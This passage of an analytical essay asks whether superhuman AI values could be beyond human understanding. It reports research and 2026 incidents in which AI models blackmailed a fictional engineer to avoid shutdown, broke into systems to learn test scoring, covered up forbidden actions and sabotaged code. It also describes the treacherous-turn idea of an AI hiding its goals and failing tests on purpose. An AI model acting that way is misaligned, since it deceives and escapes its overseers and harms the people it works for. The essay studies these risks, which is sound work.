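He also thinks people often set the wrong standard. He accepts that a system that pursued slightly wrong long-term aims as hard as possible would probably leave a world almost worthless by human standards. He even thinks a system with perfect long-term aims would take over, since people in charge would make mistakes that it could avoid. So he wants developers to avoid both kinds and build systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive their overseers, to resist being shut down or to seize power.

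A refusal of this kind concerns the act itself. Someone who refuses to lie on principle won't tell a lie today, even if honesty today will predictably lead him to tell five lies next week. He isn't trying to minimise the number of lies, even his own. An AI system that refused to resist shutdown on the same principle could be safe without sharing all of its makers' long-term hopes.

Carlsmith uses image recognition to explain why an AI's refusal to seize power could survive some strangeness in its values. A program may recognise cats in a very unhuman way, and be fooled by altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but still get most new photographs right. Finding the most catlike image possible is harder, because any oddity in the program's idea of a cat may then dominate the result. Refusing to seize power seems to him more like recognising a cat. He imagines a system that cares about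 "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The system would be dangerous only if one of those differences came up in practice and led it to do something catastrophic. Two honest people may also disagree about unusual cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them is dangerous.

This seems right about the standard, but the standard is still difficult to meet. Carlsmith himself describes several ways to fail. A system determined to reach some goal that refuses to lie may find a way to take power without lying. If its aversion to lying is too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh it, and if the aversion is too strong, the system will be too timid to be useful. An advanced mind might also have a general tendency to resist serving somebody else's will.

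How well the example of the cats applies depends on how unfamiliar the new situations are. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that has seen many forks. It will probably recognise another fork of similar design in similar light, but a wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from anything in its training. The post says the step from chatbot to running the world is about that large. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that a superintelligence would constantly be in such situations, because greater intelligence would give it options it never had in training.

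Carlsmith answers that developers could make a system more intelligent only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before trusting it with more. They wouldn't have to hope that the values they trained into a simpler system survived as it grew more intelligent. This would help a good deal, provided competition left them time. But the system would still meet its first real opportunity to seize power after the tests were over, unless people never gave it one. Carlsmith calls it extremely scary to rely on powerful systems with motives that nobody understands, and says people should try very hard to avoid doing so.

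### Training that spreads further than intended

Experiments have begun to show how training in one situation affects behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. When they asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

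In another version of the examples, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant wrote the same code, but the model trained on these examples didn't start saying that AI should rule over people. The effect of the training apparently depended on what the examples implied about the character of whoever wrote the code.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on a narrow, harmful task damages its behaviour broadly but unevenly. The model's internal activity when it read a question, measured before this training, could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. What a model has already learned therefore seems to partly determine where its behaviour goes wrong. The researchers also varied the training schedule, hoping to produce a model that learned the task equally well and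 behaved better elsewhere, but they didn't find a strong example. These results give developers some hope of predicting the damage, but training a model on a narrow task may still change it in ways they didn't intend.

### Teaching a model why

If bad conduct can spread from one situation to others, good conduct might too. The best evidence is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own models. A year earlier, researchers had put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, some of the models, acting as email agents, blackmailed an engineer after learning that he was about to shut them down and was having an affair.

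Kutasov and colleagues think the Claude models of the time did this because their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no tools to use or actions to take. They think that in an unfamiliar drama, a model fell back on what it had learned from the internet, including a lot of science fiction, about how AIs behave in dramas. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

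The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then trained it on new examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values and explained its choice, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Nearly tripling the amount of training brought it to about 1 per cent.

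The researchers also used a different set of examples, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Three million tokens of these examples (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of the direct training. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misconduct rose again, to 19 per cent.

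Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, few of which were about blackmail. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through further training by trial and reward, which might have undone it.

These results suggest that a maker can instil more than surface habits. A model that learned to advise a worried employee became less likely to blackmail an engineer, although the two situations share little except the principles involved. The experiment by Betley and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since there too the apparent reason for an action affected what the model learned from it.

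In the same study, training models directly on situations like the tests improved their test scores but not their behaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that Anthropic's audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in untested situations.

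Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the models' inner workings, was more pessimistic overall. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which some training generalized remarkably well and the most obvious kind hardly generalized at all. But it suggests that Anthropic's success in training against blackmail hasn't given it a reliable method.

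Larger models seem to behave somewhat better. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed the company's automated misalignment scores, on which lower is better. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. If bigger models simply had stranger values, one would expect the scores to rise. Kaplan cautioned that the more capable models are also better at noticing tests, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

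A model that notices it is being tested doesn't always behave better than usual. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test they are taking. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still some guide to real behavior. OpenAI says it can't put a model in every possible situation, and that a central research question is how well results from a limited set of tests apply to unfamiliar situations.

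### What agents have done in 2026

Some models have also failed outside fictional dilemmas. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test did things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Some got onto the internet and broke into websites, so far without serious consequences. Lindsey adds that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

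In one of these incidents, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. METR investigated and concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Nobody had asked them to find this out, but the aim isn't mysterious. A student who breaks into the staff room before an exam has a similar one, and developers train such agents by rewarding high scores.

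Carlsmith had noticed this pattern in 2025. When models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they mostly did so for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing the task, being helpful or staying in operation. He had not seen a model go rogue in pursuit of some bizarre long-term goal of its own, though he warned that this could change fast. The break-in fits his description. It is also a fairly clear example of what the evolution comparison predicts, because the agents pursued the score rather than the purpose it was supposed to measure.

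Recognisable motives can still lead to many kinds of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, put false labels on data and coached whistleblowers. Coaching whistleblowers might come from admirable values, but an employer who wanted an agent to do the accounts would still be alarmed to find it advising staff on how to report him.

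### From present systems to far greater ones

Makers can evidently influence the values of systems near the human level a great deal, but much less precisely than they would like. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average human would want, he would probably pick Claude, though he thinks it is close. He remains very worried about future systems.

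One worry is that developers' influence depends on their ability to judge what a system does. Kutasov and colleagues could tell that blackmail was wrong and could recognise better advice. If a far greater mind proposed a new economic policy or a design for its own successor, people might be unable to tell whether the proposal was good or only looked good. They would then be rewarding the system for impressing them, as happened with the flattering chatbot.

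Developers have also learned mostly from failures they survived. Anthropic found the blackmail, worked out a likely cause and tried several remedies over the following year. It could do this because the engineer was fictional and the model wasn't powerful enough to stop anyone from retraining it. If a system could defeat any attempt to correct it, its values would already have to be adequate, because people couldn't fix any flaws they discovered later.

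None of this shows that the values of a far greater mind would be bad. The methods that work now may keep working, and a model that understands people better may also be easier to teach. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will help with the problem. If systems somewhat more capable than today's follow instructions about as reliably as today's do, he thinks they could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. People would then depend on each generation of machines to help settle the values of the next, and a flaw that tests missed in one generation could affect the work on all later ones.

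## How a greater mind's values could be beyond human understanding

A developer can correct a flaw in a machine's values only if somebody recognises it as a flaw. According to the argument's fourth premise, people couldn't understand a far greater mind's values well enough to do that. There are four ways in which they might fail:

- They know the mind's goal but can't predict how it will pursue it.
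- They could understand the goal, but they can't find out what it is.
- The goal concerns things for which they have no concepts.
- They can state the goal but can't see why anyone would care about it.

If a greater mind answered all of people's questions honestly, its answers might be enough for them to understand its values. But people might also be unable to understand those values however they were explained, just as a swallow could not understand a mortgage.

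### Knowing the goal but not the moves

When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its programmers couldn't have predicted all its moves. If they could, they could have played as well as it did. But they knew that it would try to win. The essay *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a player gets better, you become less sure of its next move but surer of the result.

The essay imagines a second player, RandomBlue, which picks moves at random using the probabilities you would give Deep Blue's moves. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have so little idea which it will choose that you give each a 5 per cent chance, RandomBlue has a 5 per cent chance of picking each one. Your prediction of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. If only one move in 20 were good each time, RandomBlue would find ten good moves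 in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. When RandomBlue makes a strange move, it has probably blundered, but when Deep Blue does, it has probably seen something you haven't.

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to machines that act in the real world. They think a more intelligent machine's actions are harder to predict, but it is easier to predict that the machine will achieve its goals.

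The difficulty can disappear in a very simple setting such as noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that this holds only while a machine player is confined to the game. A machine that could turn its circuits into a radio and get online might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

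Knowing a machine's goal is less reassuring outside games, because how it reaches the goal matters too. Mind Matters (2019) points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. A machine with the goal of ridding a country of malaria might hand out mosquito nets, or it might drain every marsh. Still, people who knew its goal would understand far more about what was happening than a heron living in one of those marshes.

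### Goals that nobody can find

People might also fail to understand a machine's goal, even a simple one, because they can't read it from the machine's workings. Anthropic introduces its research on the inner workings of language models by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". One obstacle, described in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, is that a single artificial neuron often seems to respond to many unrelated concepts, so researchers can't simply look for a neuron that stands for honesty.

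That is ignorance about how a mind works, which may be temporary. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with ignorance about the brain. Scientists know a lot about single neurons, and anyone can understand that Bob went to the shop alone because he was angry with Alice, but scientists know little about the levels in between. People can understand Bob's anger even though nobody can find it in a brain scan. Similarly, the motive behind the OpenAI agents' break-in was easy to understand once METR had found it.

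A clever machine might hide its goal deliberately. Bostrom calls this danger a "treacherous turn", in which an unfriendly machine behaves well until it is too strong for anyone to stop. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, by the legal scholar John Danaher, lists some of the forms Bostrom thinks this could take. The machine might fail hard tests on purpose so that nobody worries about its abilities. It might even let its makers destroy it because it predicts they will build another with similar goals.

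All this time, the machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. Its makers would understand that goal as soon as they learned of it, though by then it might be too late to act. A swallow's ignorance of the barn owner's plans is different, because the swallow couldn't understand them even if the owner revealed them.

### Goals without a point, and goals without a name

A robin will follow a gardener around a flower bed because it has learned that digging turns up worms it can eat. But nothing in its life could help it understand why anyone would uncover worms and then leave them there.

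People would be in the robin's position if they met the alien birds that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, who want a prime number of stones in every nest. We could easily check whether a nest had a prime number of stones, but we can't see why it matters. The paperclip machine is similar. Its goal is easier to understand than most people's, even though the machine is often used as an example of an alien mind.

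A goal for which people had no concepts would be far stranger. Conitzer explains in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that nobody can describe an option humans couldn't have dreamed of, because a human would have to dream of it to describe it. The nearest we can get is to consider people with fewer concepts than ours. An example on Arbital is showing a sketch of an air conditioner to somebody in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. They would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

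A bright monk could have learned the physics in a few years from a patient teacher. The comparison with birds assumes that people would be like the swallow, which no teacher could help, but they might be more like the monk, depending on how wide the gap between them and the greater mind turned out to be.

The bird's position therefore resembles the last two failures of understanding, in which a goal seems pointless or concerns things the weaker party can't conceive of. The chess player and the makers of the secret paperclip machine, by contrast, could understand the prediction or information they lack.

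### Humans in the service of ants

Conitzer, a computer scientist, avoids the problem of examples by putting humans in the stronger position. He supposes that ants have somehow aligned humans with themselves, and he writes short memoirs from the humans' point of view, so the reader can see what the ants are missing.

He assumes that whatever kind of alignment the ants choose is technically possible, and he sets aside whether it would be fair to the humans. He also assumes that neither species can upgrade its brain. By alignment he means that humans do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is good for ants. He chose this meaning because people who hope to align AI usually want to keep some control over their future.

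In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their ant colony and throw spears at anteaters, and they find the work deeply satisfying. Then ants begin to die in large numbers. The humans have never studied disease, because no ant could have asked them to, and they carry on contentedly with their tasks while the colonies collapse. An AI system that did only what people already knew how to ask for might be just as useless against a danger nobody had thought of.

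The humans in the second memoir have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near the ants, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They drop each anteater beside a colony and spear it at once, but sometimes it eats many ants first, which saddens the humans. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means collecting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In most stories about reward hacking, including the one about paperclips, the makers could have foreseen the problem. The ants couldn't have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Conitzer suspects that people might likewise never understand what harmed them.

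The other memoirs try to get more help from humans without getting the farms. One set of humans may study anything they like but must act as before, as might happen if an AI system learned what to do by copying demonstrations. They soon discover that a fungus is killing the colonies, but they do nothing about it. As the colonies vanish, the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time to study.

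Another set of humans is allowed to give the ants information but not to intervene. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI system that only answers questions, such as the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The humans manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they never find a way to explain infection. An ant that knows where the anteater is still can't always get away from it.

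In the fifth memoir, humans may act on what they know, but only in ways that an ant would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop an antifungal drug, because that is too far beyond what ants understand, and the fungus eventually spreads anyway. Conitzer adds that this rule might not prevent abuse, since humans could steer healthy ants towards an anteater and then rescue them.

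The sixth group may do as they please as long as they leave certain sacred things alone, above all the Ant Hill. They fill Mars with laboratories, use other planets to protect ants from disease, meteorites and volcanoes, and are working out how to save the Earth from the ageing sun. The ants stay at home and never learn that there are other planets. This protects them better than the earlier arrangements did, but it also keeps their way of life from changing. They might have liked to live on Mars in slightly different hills. Something people hold sacred also might not exist. If people cared deeply about the welfare of ghosts, a machine that discovered there were no ghosts would have no obvious way to obey those people.

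The last memoir, by a lowly spaceship engineer, describes a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which has tried to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans. After some controversy, it has decided that certain ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can see other colonies develop quickly. The Council is extending Russell's preferred approach, in which a machine is unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour, but the ants' behaviour could not reveal a preference like this. An ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant any more, so there may be no truth about what the ants want. The Council could give up and maximise their pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

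Only the anteater farms clearly leave the ants worse off than they would be without humans. The fungus would have killed them anyway, so most of the failures are failures to help. Someone who worries mainly about safety might choose a machine that only gives advice, and Conitzer allows that people might settle for something like that. But it would be hard to stick to that choice during an epidemic if a machine were available that could stop it. He asks whether somebody would eventually give in and let the machine act.

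Conitzer concludes that the most straightforward approaches to alignment, those that researchers can test today, are the least likely to work on a mind as far above us as we are above ants. He still sees some value in them, because many researchers may have a lesser machine in mind, perhaps one that far surpasses people in only some respects, and such a machine could still be deadly.

He suggests that aligning a greater mind may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy, including whether there are moral truths. The term comes from computer science, where solving a "complete" problem would also solve every other problem in its class. Programmers often find decent approximate answers to such problems, and he hopes that people could do the same for alignment.

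### A loving relation that ends

Harris's dogs, who supposedly invented humans, have better luck than the ants until a deadly virus leads their loving owners to kill them all.

The owners' final goal is easy to understand. They want to protect their young, as a dog with puppies does. But the dogs can't understand the reason for the killing, because they have no concept of a virus. In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Harris says that such things belong to a "layer of mind and culture" that dogs don't know exists. In the Big Think video, he also worries about greater minds with instrumental goals that people "can't possibly understand".

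A machine could therefore share much of what we care about and still turn on us for reasons we couldn't follow. The dogs couldn't have predicted from their past treatment that their owners would turn on them. Ten thousand years of kindness were excellent evidence that people loved dogs, but the owners had never before had to choose between all the dogs and all the children. Poultry farmers cull healthy hens for similar reasons, though people feel less affection for hens than for dogs.

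People in the dogs' position would at least have argued. They could have asked for a quarantine, offered to live on an island, or volunteered to test a vaccine. The dogs couldn't suggest any of this because they didn't know what the problem was.

### What people lose when they don't understand

Understanding gives people several ways to protect themselves, and they can lose these when they deal with somebody more capable whom they don't understand. The lack of understanding does no harm in itself. Most surgical patients, for example, have little idea how an anaesthetic works, and they wake up perfectly well.

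People who can't understand a greater mind's values can't foresee what they will need to protect from it. A town that knows a company wants its river can hire a lawyer before the digging starts. If the town can't tell what the company wants, or has no concept of it, the town doesn't know what to defend.

Correction becomes harder too, because somebody has to notice that something is wrong. Harris hopes for a machine that would let people realign it whenever they detected "some daylight" between what it was doing and what they wanted. The ants might not notice any difference between what the farmers were doing and what the ants wanted, because as far as they could tell, humans were killing more anteaters than ever.

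Bargaining requires each side to know roughly what the other wants. Danaher quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who asks how you could reason or bargain with a machine that thinks "in dimensions you can't conceive of". A difference in speed could make bargaining even harder. Harris imagines meeting minds that think vastly faster than ours every two weeks to hear whether they still want to collaborate. By the next meeting, those minds might have forgotten why they made the last agreement.

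Consent also means less when you don't understand what you are agreeing to. An ant might walk willingly onto the Council's spaceship, but it wouldn't have agreed to leave its own generation behind. If a machine offered people something equally far beyond their understanding, they could say yes, and even be glad of it later, without having made an informed choice.

A machine whose values people could not understand would still be able to understand people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who reasoned that a vastly more intelligent machine could predict and exploit people, who could neither negotiate with it nor contest its decisions. For example, the machine might know exactly which offer a negotiator would accept, while the negotiator might not know what the machine was trying to obtain.

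The danger depends partly on which kind of understanding people lack. If they know a machine's goal but see no point in it, they can still predict what the machine will do, look for signs of trouble and offer it a deal, such as promising paperclips to a machine that wants them. A hidden goal is more dangerous in this respect, even if it is ordinary, because people don't know what to watch for or what to offer. A goal beyond human concepts would be the worst case, because even an honest machine couldn't explain it to people.

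### Whether the argument defeats itself

If people can't understand a greater mind's values, it is hard to see how they could know that those values would harm them. The third premise is that the mind's values diverge from human interests, but if the fourth is true, it seems that no one could tell.

Danaher finds a similar difficulty in a debate about God. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God wouldn't allow pointless suffering, such as a deer burning in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. "Sceptical theists" reply that God may have reasons beyond our understanding, so we can't know that the suffering is pointless. Their critics say anyone who took this seriously wouldn't know whether to help a badly injured child, because the child's pain might also serve some greater good.

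Danaher thinks Bostrom reasons like the theists, who refuse to conclude that something is evil because it looks evil, when he says that a machine's good behaviour in tests doesn't show that it is safe. In 2015 Danaher saw two ways to take this and didn't choose between them. Perhaps the suspicion is absurd, since people could just as well suspect a self-driving car of secretly biding its time, and they should go on relying on careful tests. Or perhaps it is justified, in which case they should be even more worried than Bostrom and stop developing AI. They then couldn't even be sure that a machine that benefits them now is doing them good in the long run.

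The suspicion has since become harder to call absurd, because some models do behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. But anyone who dismisses a machine's kindness as evidence of good values, because its reasons may be beyond human understanding, can't treat its apparent cruelty as proof of bad ones.

The economist Tyler Cowen draws a more cheerful conclusion from our ignorance. He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press would do and nobody can foresee what AI will do, so human extinction is only one distant possibility among many and people should press ahead. He also gives what seems a fair warning that people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into gloom, because destruction is easier to imagine than the many ways a society might hold together.

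*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, replies with the example of a starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. We would have no idea what its crew wanted. They might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, or they might all be dead. But we couldn't list 99 harmless possibilities and conclude that the chance of disaster was only 1 per cent, because we would have no reason to think all the possibilities equally likely.

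History doesn't settle the matter either. Alexander notes that none of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, but by his count, more intelligent species wiped out about a dozen human ancestors and took their place. The first record suggests a risk of about 0 per cent and the second about 100 per cent.

Alexander says that you should give a statement you know nothing about a 50 per cent chance of being true, but that can't be right as a general rule. You would have to give the same chance to "the crew will harm us" and "the crew will harm us on a Tuesday", even though the second is less likely. Complete ignorance gives no reason to expect either disaster or safety.

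The best answer to the self-defeat objection is that people could predict some things about a greater mind without understanding its values. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a huge alien machine whose purpose we might not know. If we found superconducting cables in it, we could still guess that it moved electricity around, because that is useful for so many purposes. In the same way, people might predict that a greater mind would want energy and materials without knowing what it wanted them for. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the book's distinction between predicting a path and predicting where it ends. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt, even though nobody can follow every molecule.

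People also know a lot about what they themselves need, including breathable air, food, and temperatures within a fairly narrow range. A mind that rearranged the world for some unrelated purpose would have no particular reason to keep all of these as they are. People can worry about that without knowing the purpose, just as a swallow can lose its nest to a housing estate without understanding what the estate is for.

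This answer replaces a claim about the mind's values with a claim about how much they would disturb the world. It is weakest for goals beyond human concepts, because we can't tell how much energy or space such a goal would take. A greater mind might be satisfied with very little, or it might value people for reasons they couldn't appreciate, as the barn's owner values her swallows. A proponent of the argument can still claim that people would have no good reason to count on this and no way to check it, but not that the mind's values would probably be bad just because people couldn't understand them.

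A walker who finds a strange mushroom can't tell whether it is poisonous. She knows that some mushrooms are, which is reason enough to leave it alone if she has other food. If she were starving, she might reasonably take the risk. Conitzer's ants would be wise to fear humans whose purposes they couldn't understand, but they had no defence against the fungus without those humans.

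## Whether the gap in understanding would be as wide as the one between birds and humans

People could ask a greater intelligence questions, and it could answer in their own language, whereas birds can't question humans. How much this would help depends on whether the gap was one of degree or of kind. Enough teaching could close a gap of degree, like the one between a schoolchild and a physicist, but not a gap of kind, like the one between a physicist and a bird.

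Even a mind with Vinge's strong superhumanity, which is better in kind than a human one, might not be as far beyond human understanding as humans are beyond a swallow's. It might have ideas that people would never have found on their own but could learn.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks no mind could be as far above humans as humans are above birds. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood.

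Deutsch's argument draws on the theory of computing. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time, so a phone with enough storage could eventually do a supercomputer's work. Deutsch thinks human brains are universal in this sense, and that people's ability to invent and criticise explanations has no built-in limit. If so, a greater mind could differ from a human one only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with paper and computers. He thinks believing that some of the world is beyond human explanation is much like believing in the supernatural.

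History gives some support to the view that the gap would be narrower. Nothing in the lives of Stone Age hunters prepared them for quantum mechanics, yet their descendants worked it out with much the same brains. Unlike birds, they had language to share ideas, writing to store them, and mathematics to reason about things they couldn't picture, such as a space with ten dimensions.

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles follows the biologist John Maynard Smith in treating human intelligence as the result of a jump, rather than a small step up from chimpanzees. On this view, language was one of eight major transitions in the history of life. If so, the gap between a swallow and a person is a poor guide to the gap between a person and a greater mind, because there may be no second jump.

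Miles also claims that evolution can't produce anything much cleverer than humans anywhere in the universe, because natural selection stops favouring intelligence once culture holds large groups together. Even if he is right, this limits only natural selection, and engineers have plenty of reasons to keep making machines more intelligent. The jump that came with language is also poor evidence that there couldn't be another, since no animal before it could have imagined what language would make possible.

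### What a mind can't reach

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human understanding has limits, as every other animal's does. In a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to anything it can't grasp through its ways of forming concepts. A monkey can grasp things closed to a rat, and people can grasp things closed to a monkey. People would be surprisingly lucky if nothing were closed to them.

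McGinn's own example is consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people will never discover that property. People can observe their experiences only by introspection and the brain only by examining it from the outside, and he argues that neither method can give them the concept that would connect the two.

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that a monkey can't even understand the questions it fails to answer, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. That is some reason to hope for an answer, though it doesn't guarantee one. The objection also doesn't cover questions that nobody has asked, and if any of those are beyond human understanding, nobody could list them.

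Philosophers haven't settled who is right. Even if Deutsch is, people could still be in serious trouble, because his claim is only about what they can understand in principle. If a language model does 100 billion calculations for each word it writes, someone doing one calculation a second by hand, without sleeping, would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single word, and she still wouldn't know why the calculations led to that word.

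Deutsch could fairly reply that understanding something means finding a short explanation of it, which doesn't require repeating every step. But a short explanation may not exist, or it may be short only for a mind with a much better memory. A person can hold only a few items in mind at once and has one lifetime to study. If she would need 200 years to understand why a machine wants to dam her river, she is no better off when it builds the dam than if she could never have understood. A large enough difference in degree would therefore be as dangerous as a difference in kind. How much people can hope to understand depends on how far a greater mind's ideas can be compressed and taught, and there is now some evidence about that.

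### Chess lessons from a machine

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its internal activity for ideas that human players lacked. They looked for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it selected from those it rejected, and kept the ones that seemed to be missing from human chess and that another network could learn from examples.

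Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the new ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted fresh positions of the same type. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that goes beyond what humans now know but that people can still understand.

This result favours Deutsch, but the study had only four players, and part of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. They were also among the best in the world, and an ordinary club player might not have understood the same lessons. The researchers kept only ideas that another network could learn, which probably excluded the hardest ones to teach. The study shows that people can learn some of a superhuman system's ideas, but it doesn't establish what share they can learn.

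### Checking a proof and understanding it

A much harder test came in mathematics on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), specialists confirmed the next day that the proof was valid and that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis.

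Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians have long known efficient ways to compute the determinants of large grids. The new proofs establish that there is no efficient way to compute the permanent using additions and multiplications.

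Lean checks a proof with a small piece of code called the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People who trust the kernels don't need to follow the proof, but they do have to make sure the computer has proved the statement they care about.

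Understanding a proof is different from checking it. For example, the sum of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 is always a square, as in 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A computer can check every line of a proof of this. But a child who lays out the squares as grids of pebbles can see that each new odd number forms an L-shaped border around the previous square. She then understands why the rule is true, and she might try something similar with cubes.

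Mathematicians verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day but understood almost none of it. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify it, said, "we just don't know what the proof is" (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*). Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said people had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof (The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*).

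On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a much shorter version, with about 76,000 lines, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to read the original and less than a month to read the shorter version. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the original code, and that much of the rest set out established theory that Lean's library had lacked.

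Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has explained the proof's central argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that others have written accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but that nobody had independently reviewed them in full by the start of December. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are starting to understand the proof.

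Mathematicians are at an earlier stage in understanding the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Anthropic's paper is only 70 pages long, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that, according to the paper's repository, no human mathematician had checked it when it was released. Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, called the progress unprecedented, and РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that researchers need time to study the proofs and see where else the methods apply.

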